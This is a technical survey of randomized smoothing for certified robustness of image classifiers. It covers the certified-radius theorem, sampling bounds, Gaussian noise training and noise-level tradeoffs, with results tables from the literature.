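# Training base classifiers for randomized smoothing

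## What smoothing asks of the base classifier

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into one whose predictions have a mathematical guarantee of robustness. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If the margin of votes is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the original image can alter the prediction. The margin depends on the base classifier, and most classifiers do badly unless they are trained for smoothing.

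Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) define an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that lies within some small distance $\epsilon$ of a normal input $x$ but gets a different label. One of their examples is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. Another is a stop sign with stickers on it, which people still recognize easily but a network may not.

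Distance here means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled to between 0 and 1. A perturbation of L2 norm 1.0 could change one pixel value from 0 to 1, a hundred values by 0.1 each, or a thousand by about 0.03 each.

Many defenses against such perturbations are empirical, meaning that they resist the attacks their designers tried. Stronger attacks later broke many of them. A certified defense proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction for a given input. Most certified methods have to analyze the network's internals, and in 2019 none of those worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing worked at that scale because it treats the network as a black box and only counts its predictions.

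### The vote and its radius

The construction starts from a base classifier $f$, which can be any function that takes an image and returns one class. Fix a noise level $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ lands on every pixel value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

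The probability of that most likely class, $p_A$, is the share of the vote it would get with infinitely many noisy copies.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far $x$ can move before the winner can change. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same construction, but with smaller radii. The general formula also involves the share of the runner-up class. In practice nearly everyone replaces that share with its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, and the formula shrinks to

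$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF): the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p_A$. For every perturbation with L2 norm less than $R$, the smoothed classifier returns the same class as before. $R$ is the certified radius.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ the numbers run as follows.

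| $p_A$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ | Certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

A bare majority of the vote certifies a radius near zero. Raising the vote share from 90% to 99% adds about 0.52 to the radius, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds another 0.38, although the second step changes only nine more votes in every thousand. A base classifier that is right on most noisy copies therefore gives a modest radius at best, and a large radius requires it to be right on nearly all of them.

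The formula uses only $f$'s winning share $p_A$ at $x$, so it has to cover the worst case among all functions with that share. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation $\delta$. Moving the cloud of noisy copies a distance $\|\delta\|$ towards that boundary lowers the winner's share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For any other $f$ with the same $p_A$, the winner keeps at least as large a share.

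The guarantee is also tight. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than the general formula allows, some base classifier has the same vote shares, yet its smoothed prediction changes. Proving a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about $f$ than those shares. Under this certificate, there are two ways to increase the radius: raising $\sigma$, which lowers accuracy, or training a base classifier with a higher $p_A$.

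### Bounding p_A by sampling

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it, and does so cautiously. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues laid out, and that most later work has kept, has four steps:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through $f$ and take the most common class as a guess at the winner.
2. Run a fresh batch of $N = 100{,}000$ noisy copies and count how many of them $f$ assigns to that class.
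3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ (the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard one for proportions) that fails with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The number $N$ is the certification budget. The second step uses a fresh batch because picking the winning class and estimating its share from the same votes would bias the estimate upward.

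The resulting radius is a slight underestimate. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies go to the winner, the lower bound on $p_A$ comes out near 0.989 instead of 0.99, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the difference costs about 0.02 of radius. The bound bites harder at the very top. Suppose all 100,000 votes agree. The true $p_A$ might be exactly 1, in which case the true radius is infinite, but a finite sample cannot establish that. The most that one can conclude with 99.9% confidence is

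$$p_A \;\ge\; \alpha^{1/N} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993,$$

and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.8. No input can get a certified radius above about $3.8\sigma$, however good the network. (Cohen and colleagues read the limit off a plot as roughly $4\sigma$; Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give 3.8, which is what the formula yields.) For the usual noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 the ceilings are about 0.95, 1.9 and 3.8. Buying more samples hardly helps: a budget of one million would lift the ceiling only to about $4.3\sigma$.

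The sampling budget makes certification slow. On a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each small CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on replacing the sampling with a trained estimator, estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a radius is much faster, taking about 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies. According to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a tight bound still typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per input.

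### How large the noise is

The Gaussian noise used in smoothing is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 numbers. Independent noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on each of them has an L2 norm of about $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 28$. The norm is almost always close to 28 because the random fluctuations average out over so many coordinates. Certified radii at this noise level are around 1. The noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, whereas a perturbation of norm 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than 2% of that range.

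Noise of length 28 protects only against perturbations up to a length of about 1 because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and its standard deviation along any one of them is only 0.5. An attacker who moves the input a distance of 1 in one direction shifts the noise distribution by two standard deviations along that line, which is a substantial shift. The radius formula expresses distance in multiples of this standard deviation.

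For the base classifier, however, the full 28 matters, because every image it receives during smoothing is heavily corrupted. In high dimensions almost none of the noisy copies fall near the original, and Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high $\sigma$ the distributions of natural images and their noisy versions practically do not overlap. A network trained on clean images has therefore had no training on inputs like these. The theorem still applies to it, since the theorem holds for any $f$, but nothing in that training would lead the network to label the noisy inputs correctly.

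In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how networks trained on clean images perform under smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the clean-trained network's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, and 7% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.25. The same architecture trained on noisy images reached 77% accuracy, with 59% of images correct and certified at that radius. On ImageNet, the clean-trained network classified 12% of images correctly and certified 4% at radius 0.5, compared with 70% and 52% for the noise-trained network. Six years later, Lin and colleagues reported the same sharp drop on both datasets.

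The 7% is a little odd, because a network that spread its votes at random over ten classes would never reach a majority and would certify nothing. Chance accuracy with some certificates suggests a network that gives most noisy images the same label, whatever they show, and is right one time in ten. If so, its votes are steady and its radii are valid, but the classifier is useless, because a certified radius guarantees only that the prediction will not change, not that it is correct. The base classifier must return the true class on noisy copies of $x$, and it must do so nearly every time.

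### Certified accuracy and the average certified radius

The standard measure combines the two requirements. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. At $r = 0$ this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images, or clean accuracy. The base network's own accuracy on those images is a separate quantity and plays no part in the vote. These figures are approximate because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but certified accuracy barely changed when Cohen and colleagues corrected for this.

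The curve of certified accuracy against $r$ slopes down from clean accuracy and drops to zero at the sampling ceiling. Two networks' curves often cross, with one ahead at small radii and the other at large ones, which makes it unclear which network is better. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) gives this difficulty as the reason for also reporting a single number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. ACR became the field's most common metric, though Sun and colleagues now argue for abandoning it.

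ACR equals the area under the curve, and the reason takes two lines. Let $R_i$ be the certified radius of test input $i$, or zero if the prediction is wrong, and let $m$ be the number of inputs. Certified accuracy at $r$ is the fraction of inputs with $R_i \ge r$. Integrating over all radii,

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}[R_i \ge r]\,dr \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \int_0^{R_i} dr \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m R_i .$$

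Each input adds $1/m$ to the curve's height at every $r$ below its own radius, so it contributes its radius divided by $m$ to the area under the curve.

Published tables allow a rough check. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images at $\sigma = 0.25$, Zhai and colleagues list certified accuracies of 0.75, 0.60, 0.43 and 0.26 at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and zero from radius 1.0 on, which is past the ceiling of 0.95. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of $0.25 \times (0.75/2 + 0.60 + 0.43 + 0.26) = 0.416$, which matches the ACR in their table. The three-digit match is partly luck because the points are so far apart, and the same estimate is off by up to 0.035 for the other rows at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.5.

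### The usual test setting

Most work on training base classifiers reports results in Cohen and colleagues' setting, which makes numbers from different years roughly comparable. On CIFAR-10, the base classifier is a ResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers, and certification covers the whole test set of 10,000 images. On ImageNet, it is a ResNet-50, and certification covers only 500 images, every hundredth image in the validation set, because it takes so much computation. The noise levels are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with a separately trained network for each, and both $N = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ carry over. The noise is added to the image before the network standardizes its colors, so $\sigma$ and $R$ both refer to the original pixel scale, which matters when comparing radii.

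An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points when measured on the 500 ImageNet images, compared with 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Comparing two methods on the same 500 images removes some of that uncertainty, but a lead of a point or two on ImageNet is still weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

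## 2018 to 2019: training on images with Gaussian noise

The obvious way to fix a base classifier that fails on noisy images is to train it on noisy images, and the first group to prove a guarantee for smoothing did this from the start. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) based their guarantee on differential privacy, which adds noise to a database's answers so that changing one record barely alters their distribution. They treated the pixels of an image as the records and called the defense PixelDP. It predicts the class with the highest average score over many noisy runs, rather than the class with the most votes. The scores are softmax outputs, which are positive and sum to one over the classes, and their average over the noise is now called the soft smoothed classifier.

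PixelDP inserts a layer into the network that adds fresh random noise each time an image passes through, in both training and prediction. Training otherwise keeps the original loss and optimizer, and each step uses one noise draw per image. The guarantee needs noise only at prediction time, but Lecuyer and colleagues found that leaving it out of training gave "near-zero certified accuracy". Their explanation is that training with noise pushes the network to score the true label highly at the points around an image where noise is likely to land. This widens the gap between the true label's average score and those of the other labels, and the guarantee depends on that gap.

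Noise can be added to the image itself or further inside the network. If it is added inside the network, training can scale up the layers before it, which makes the noise relatively small and voids the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues had to constrain those layers throughout training to prevent this. Adding noise to the image avoids the problem because training cannot rescale the pixels. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small separate autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with noise, put it in front of an already trained classifier, and fine-tuned the classifier for a few steps. This produced the first certified model for ImageNet.

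### The loss and the training loop

Cohen and colleagues used the simplest version of the idea: Gaussian noise on the image, at the same $\sigma$ in training as in smoothing. Write $F_c(x)$ for the network's softmax output for class $c$, so that the base classifier $f$ returns the class with the largest $F_c(x)$. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss in Gaussian training is

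$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[-\log F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The term in brackets is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. It is zero when the network gives the true class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The expectation over the noise has no closed form, so training estimates it from $m$ draws per image:

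$$\hat L_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon_{ij}).$$

With $m = 1$ this is ordinary data augmentation, and one pass through the training loop looks like this:

1. Take a batch of labeled images, and crop and flip them at random.
2. Draw new Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel value of every image, and add it.
3. Standardize the color channels, run the noisy images through the network, and compute the cross-entropy against the original labels.
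4. Backpropagate and update the weights by stochastic gradient descent.

Each image gets new noise every time it comes up in training, so the network cannot memorize particular noisy copies. The network is never trained on the clean images. Adding the noise takes almost no extra computation. Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet network in about three days on four graphics cards.

The estimate $\hat L_m$ is correct on average for any $m$, and a larger $m$ makes it less noisy, but for this loss extra draws are a poor use of computation. Suppose each training step can afford $C$ passes through the network, split into $C/m$ images with $m$ noisy copies each. If $V_{\text{image}}$ is the variance of the gradient between images and $V_{\text{noise}}$ its variance between noisy copies of one image, the variance of the batch gradient is

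$$\frac{V_{\text{image}}}{C/m} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{C} = \frac{m\,V_{\text{image}} + V_{\text{noise}}}{C},$$

which is smallest at $m=1$. A new image is worth more than another copy of an old one. Larger values of $m$ become useful when the loss itself averages or compares the outputs on several copies of the same image, as in several later methods.

### From the vote to the cross-entropy

The smoothed classifier depends on votes, and the cross-entropy contains no votes. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues connect the two. Let $p_i$ be the probability that $f$ labels a noisy copy of $x_i$ correctly. When $p_i$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier is right on $x_i$ and $p_i$ is the $p_A$ in the radius formula. A sensible goal is therefore to maximize

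$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\varepsilon) = y_i\big].$$

Gradient descent cannot work on this directly. The indicator is 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one, so a small change in the weights almost never changes it. Cohen and colleagues replace it with the softmax output $F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)$, a smooth approximation, and the goal becomes $\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon [F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)]$, the log-probability that the soft smoothed classifier gives to the true class. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality then gives

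$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\log F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\big],$$

and the right-hand side, averaged over the images, is exactly $-L$. Lowering the loss raises a floor under the soft objective.

That is weaker than the appendix's conclusion that minimizing the cross-entropy "will maximize" the soft objective, because a lower bound need not have the same optimum as the objective it bounds. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) restates the argument in terms of losses but calls the noisy-training loss a lower bound on the smoothed loss. Changing the sign reverses the inequality, so for cross-entropy it is an upper bound, which is the kind of bound needed when minimizing a loss.

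An artificial example shows how much the two steps can distort the objective. Suppose that network A gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy of an image, while network B gives it 0.99 on 95% of the copies and 0.1 on the rest. A wins every vote and would certify the maximum radius of about $3.8\sigma$, while B wins 95% of the votes and certifies about $1.6\sigma$. But the loss is 0.51 for A and only 0.12 for B, so Gaussian training favors B. The softmax step causes this, since it rewards confidence and a vote does not. Jensen's inequality slightly offsets the effect by raising B's loss to about twice the negative log of its average softmax output, because B's outputs vary from copy to copy. A's outputs do not vary, so its loss is not raised. The cross-entropy therefore already contains a mild penalty on variation under noise, which stability training later made explicit.

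Even if both approximations were exact, training would still optimize average accuracy under noise rather than a radius. The table compares how much some improvements in $p_i$ increase each quantity.

| Change in $p_i$ | Gain in $\log p_i$ | Gain in certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.69 | none (below one half) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.18 | $0.25\sigma$ |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.10 | $1.04\sigma$ |
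| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.01 | $0.76\sigma$ |

The logarithm increases most with progress on images that the network mostly gets wrong, and very little with the last few votes, which contribute most of the radius. This would not matter if the network had unlimited capacity, because $p_i = 1$ on every image is optimal for both goals. Under heavy noise no network achieves this, so the choice of goal determines which images the network uses its capacity on.

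### Smoothing a network that never saw noise

Although the argument for it has gaps, training with Gaussian noise works far better than training without noise. Lin and colleagues give a recent comparison at $\sigma = 0.5$ with the usual certification budget. The entries are certified accuracies in percent.

| Radius | CIFAR-10, clean-trained | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, clean-trained | ImageNet, noise-trained |
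|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 63.4 | 0.4 | 56.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 | 52.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 41.4 | 0.2 | 45.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 | 34.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the clean-trained network does slightly worse than random guessing, which is possible because abstentions count as errors. On ImageNet, 0.4% would be two of the usual 500 test images. The figures in the noise-trained columns are within about three percentage points of those Cohen and colleagues reported at this noise level in 2019, so the baseline looks sound.

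Lin and colleagues made the comparison to motivate their own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, which they present as a way to certify networks trained without noise. They report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. Instead of counting votes on noisy copies, the method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around the clean image, works out how noise would spread the class scores under that approximation, and samples votes from the result. A linear approximation is reasonable for small noise, but the noise here is large, with an L2 norm of about 28. Sampling the clean-trained network's votes directly gives an accuracy of 8.4%, when it would be near 85% if the approximation described how the network really votes. Because the radius formula needs the real $p_A$, the reported figures are poor evidence that training can do without noise.

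### When training noise helps and when it harms

The experiments don't show whether noisy training is always the right choice or only suits image data. Pal and Sulam (2023) study this question theoretically in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* and conclude that the answer depends on how the classes are arranged in the input space.

They consider two classes, 0 and 1, on a bounded domain. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class 1. They assume perfect learning, so training on clean data yields the best possible classifier, which returns 1 wherever $h(x) \ge 0.5$. Training on noisy data yields the same rule applied to a blurred $h$, in which the value at each point is the average of $h$ over the noise. Smoothing then blurs the resulting classifier, using noise that can differ in strength from the training noise. The theory compares the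 clean error of the smoothed classifier with the error of the best classifier without smoothing. It does not cover certified radii.

Whether noisy training helps depends on what Pal and Sulam call the interference distance, the gap between separate regions of class 1. When this gap is large relative to the noise, noisy training only hurts. If class 1 is a ball surrounded by class 0, more than half of the noise around a point just inside the surface falls outside the ball. Smoothing therefore flips the point to class 0, which shrinks the ball, and noisy training has already shrunk it once in the same way. Pal and Sulam prove that for a family of such well-separated distributions, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball, any amount of training noise gives a higher error than none. They also prove an upper bound on the extra error for arbitrary class regions, which grows with both training noise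 and smoothing noise. A growing upper bound does not by itself mean a growing error, but the bound is tight for the well-separated family.

Noisy training can help when the regions are close together, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose class 1 occupies the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2, class 0 occupies everything else, and the data lie evenly between 0 and 2.2. The classifier is smoothed with uniform noise over a window of width 4.2. The two intervals have a total length of 2.0, less than half the window, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 everywhere and is wrong on 91% of the data. If the base classifier is instead trained with noise over a window of width 0.5, it labels the gap as class 1, because class 1 covers a length of 0.3, more than half the window, around any point in the gap. The class 1 region is then 2.2 long, more than half the smoothing window,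 so the smoothed classifier returns class 1 across the whole range of the data and is wrong only in the gap, which holds 9% of the data. If the gap were 0.3 wide, the same training noise would not fill it and would not help.

Much of this may not carry over to images. The theorems assume perfect learning, so the classifier trained on clean data is correct everywhere in the domain, including at noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues attributed such a classifier's failure to its unfamiliarity with noisy images. The assumption rules out that cause, so the theorems concern only the geometry of the classes.

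There is also a problem with the formula for the noise-trained classifier. Given a noisy input $z$, the best guess at its label should weight each possible original $z-v$ by how common that original is in the data. With $p_X$ for the density of the data and $p_V$ for that of the noise, the probability of class 1 is

$$\mathbb{P}(Y=1 \mid X+V=z) = \frac{\int h(z-v)\,p_X(z-v)\,p_V(v)\,dv}{\int p_X(z-v)\,p_V(v)\,dv}.$$

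Pal and Sulam's derivation leaves out $p_X$. This makes no difference where the data are evenly spread, so the results about specially constructed distributions should still hold. Natural images, however, are far from evenly spread. Subtracting random noise from a noisy photograph almost always gives an even noisier picture, not a plausible original, so the simple average is a poor guide to what a network trained on noisy photographs would learn.

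The experiments fit the theory in the simple setting. Pal and Sulam scattered discs of class 1 over a square and varied the minimum gap between them. At the largest gap, training without noise was best for every strength of smoothing. At smaller gaps, some training noise helped if the smoothing noise was strong enough. They then trained networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 over a fine grid of training noise levels from 0 to 1, and smoothed each network at several levels. Training with some noise was always better than training without it. They take this as a sign that real images have a small interference distance, but nobody has an efficient way to measure that distance on real data. Noisy training would also help just as much if the problem were simply that networks trained on clean images are unfamiliar with noisy ones.

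Pal and Sulam also found that the best training noise often differed from the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues had earlier held the smoothing noise at 0.5 and varied the training noise. They found lower certified accuracy whenever the two differed, and too little training noise reduced it more than too much. These results need not conflict, because Pal and Sulam measured only clean accuracy, and a mismatch that slightly improves clean accuracy can leave too few votes to certify larger radii.

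Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, show that fewer functions can fit the training set once it includes noise. They conclude that the smoothed classifier is less expressive, which can lower its test accuracy, but that its test accuracy is also closer to its training accuracy. Based on experiments with random labels, they attribute both effects to the noise in training and not to the smoothing that follows.

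### Aiming at a radius

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues suspected that training the base classifier to maximize the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at a chosen radius $r$ could work better than Gaussian training. Under that goal, an image counts only if $p_i$ is at least $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, this means 84% of the votes for a radius of 0.5 and 98% for a radius of 1.0. The cross-entropy has no such threshold. However, counting the images that meet the threshold gives no useful gradient, for the same reason that counting votes does not, so a training method with this goal needs a differentiable substitute for the certificate.

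## 2019 to 2020: choosing the noise level, and what larger noise costs

The noise level $\sigma$, the one special setting in Gaussian training, largely determines which radii can be certified, although the training does not target any particular radius. The standard setup uses one $\sigma$ for every input, and varying it between inputs requires a separate proof. Certifying a target radius $r$ requires a vote share of $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, which falls as $\sigma$ rises.

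| Target radius | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | out of reach | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | out of reach | out of reach | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | out of reach | out of reach | 99.9% |
| Sampling ceiling | 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

"Out of reach" means that a radius can't be certified with the usual 100,000 noisy copies. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 1.0 requires 99.997% of the vote, but even 100,000 unanimous votes establish only 99.993%.

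The table favors more noise throughout because it doesn't account for noise hiding the content of the image, which lowers $p_A$ as $\sigma$ rises. Doubling $\sigma$ increases an image's radius only if $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ falls by less than half. An image with 99% of the vote at $\sigma = 0.25$ has a radius of 0.58, and its radius is larger at $\sigma = 0.5$ if it keeps more than 88% of the vote. An image with 60% of the vote at $\sigma = 0.25$ has a radius of only 0.06. If doubling the noise lowers its share by just over ten points, it loses its certificate, although the correct class may still have the most votes. More noise therefore tends to increase the radii of images the network classifies easily and remove the certificates of images it barely gets right.

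Raising $\sigma$ also does not automatically multiply the certified radius of easy images. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues analyze a two-class linear classifier. If an input lies a distance $D$ from the decision boundary, its vote share is $\Phi(D/\sigma)$, and the formula returns a radius of exactly $D$ at every noise level. In this case, raising $\sigma$ only lifts the sampling ceiling.

### The measured tradeoff

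Cohen and colleagues reported these certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent (the zeros at $\sigma = 0.25$ follow from the ceiling).

| $\sigma$ | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The summary table at the front of their paper lists the best noise level for each of four radii. Certified and clean accuracy are 49% and 67% at radius 0.5, 37% and 57% at radius 1.0, and 12% and 44% at radius 3.0. For radius 2.0, the table lists $\sigma = 0.5$, with 19% certified and 57% clean accuracy. That row must be a mistake, because 2.0 is above the maximum certifiable radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ and the appendix lists 0% there. The 19% belongs to $\sigma = 1.0$, where clean accuracy is 44%, 13 points lower than in the summary table.

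The drop from 29% to 0% between radius 1.5 and 2.0 at $\sigma = 0.5$ is also partly due to the sampling budget. Some of those images may well be robust at 2.0. With a million noisy copies, the procedure could certify an image at that radius if no more than 15 votes went to other classes.

On CIFAR-10 the same experiment gave these figures.

| $\sigma$ | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
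|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Taking the best entry in each column gives the upper envelope of the four curves: 83, 61, 43, 32, 22, 17 and 14. The envelope is useful to someone who cares about a single radius and can choose $\sigma$ to suit it, but no one network achieves all of these values. The network with 14% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 has a clean accuracy of 47%, compared with the envelope's 83%.

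The envelope also doesn't show how close some of the choices are. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy is 43% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 42% with $\sigma = 0.25$, a difference within sampling error, but clean accuracy is 11 points lower with $\sigma = 0.5$. At radius 1.0, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.0$ tie at 22%, with clean accuracies of 66% and 47%. The curves for neighboring noise levels on CIFAR-10 cross at a radius of about twice the smaller $\sigma$, where the network trained with the smaller $\sigma$ needs 97.7% of the vote. On ImageNet, the smaller noise level stays ahead to a larger multiple of its $\sigma$. At radius 1.5, $\sigma = 0.5$ still leads $\sigma = 1.0$ by 29% to 26%, though a three-point lead on 500 images could be sampling error.

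Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, so it could fall while true robustness rises. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* instead measures an upper bound, the accuracy of smoothed classifiers under attack. Gao and colleagues applied a 20-step attack designed for smoothing to classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $\sigma$ grew. Accuracy under attack started low, rose towards clean accuracy, and then declined with it once $\sigma$ passed a certain level. Since this upper bound also falls under heavy noise, the loss of accuracy is not just an artifact of a conservative certificate.

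Gao and colleagues connect the decline to a theorem. They model a noise-trained classifier as a weighted vote among the training images' labels, where each image's weight falls off with distance in the same way as the noise density. Below some threshold of $\sigma$, every training image outweighs all the others combined at its own location, so the classifier can fit any labeling. Above the threshold, surrounding images of other classes can outweigh a training image at its own location, and the classifier then mislabels it.

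This threshold probably does not matter at the usual noise levels. With 50,000 training images and Gaussian noise, the other images cannot together outweigh an image whose nearest neighbor is more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 50{,}000} \approx 4.7\sigma$ away. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, which puts two unrelated images about 16 apart. Nearest neighbors are closer, but probably few are within 4.7, the threshold at $\sigma = 1$. In the experiments, accuracy on the training images fell along with test accuracy, so the networks failed to fit labels that the theorem mostly still allows. Limited capacity or limited training seems the more likely cause.

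### Why larger images tolerate more noise

At $\sigma = 1.0$, the ImageNet network classifies 44% of images correctly among 1,000 classes, while the CIFAR-10 network classifies 47% correctly among only ten. The higher resolution of ImageNet images partly explains why the gap is so small. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$. The bird is easy to recognize in the large version but hard to make out in the small one.

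The proof uses averaging. Suppose a smoothed classifier works on small images with noise level $\sigma$. An image with twice as many pixels along each side can be classified by adding noise of level $2\sigma$, averaging every 2-by-2 block of pixels, and passing the result to the original base classifier. The average of four independent noise values of standard deviation $2\sigma$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, so the base classifier receives the same inputs as before. The votes are therefore the same, and the certified radius doubles because it is proportional to the noise level. Going from 56 to 224 pixels per side takes two of these steps, which multiplies the radius by four.

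The doubled radius covers only the same visible change as before, because copying each pixel's change in the small image into the matching 2-by-2 block of the large one doubles the L2 norm of the change. The argument does show that the radius smoothing can certify grows with resolution, which answers the worry that a fixed L2 radius covers smaller visible changes on larger images. It also gives a reason not to reuse a value of $\sigma$ from CIFAR-10 on ImageNet.

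### Training at one noise level and certifying at another

Cohen and colleagues found that, with smoothing noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, training at any other noise level lowered certified accuracy, especially when the training noise was weaker. This suggests that each value of $\sigma$ is best served by its own network, so choosing among several values takes more compute.

The result is unsurprising given the L2 norm of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image, which is about 14 at $\sigma = 0.25$, 28 at 0.5 and 55 at 1.0. The ranges of norms at these levels do not overlap, so training at one level never includes noise of the strength used at another. The asymmetry is also plausible. A network trained to recognize objects under heavy noise gets an easier image when the noise is lighter, while a network trained on light noise gets a harder image than any in its training when the noise is heavier. Training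 with no noise is the extreme case, and Gao and colleagues found that such networks collapse at a much smaller $\sigma$ than noise-trained ones do.

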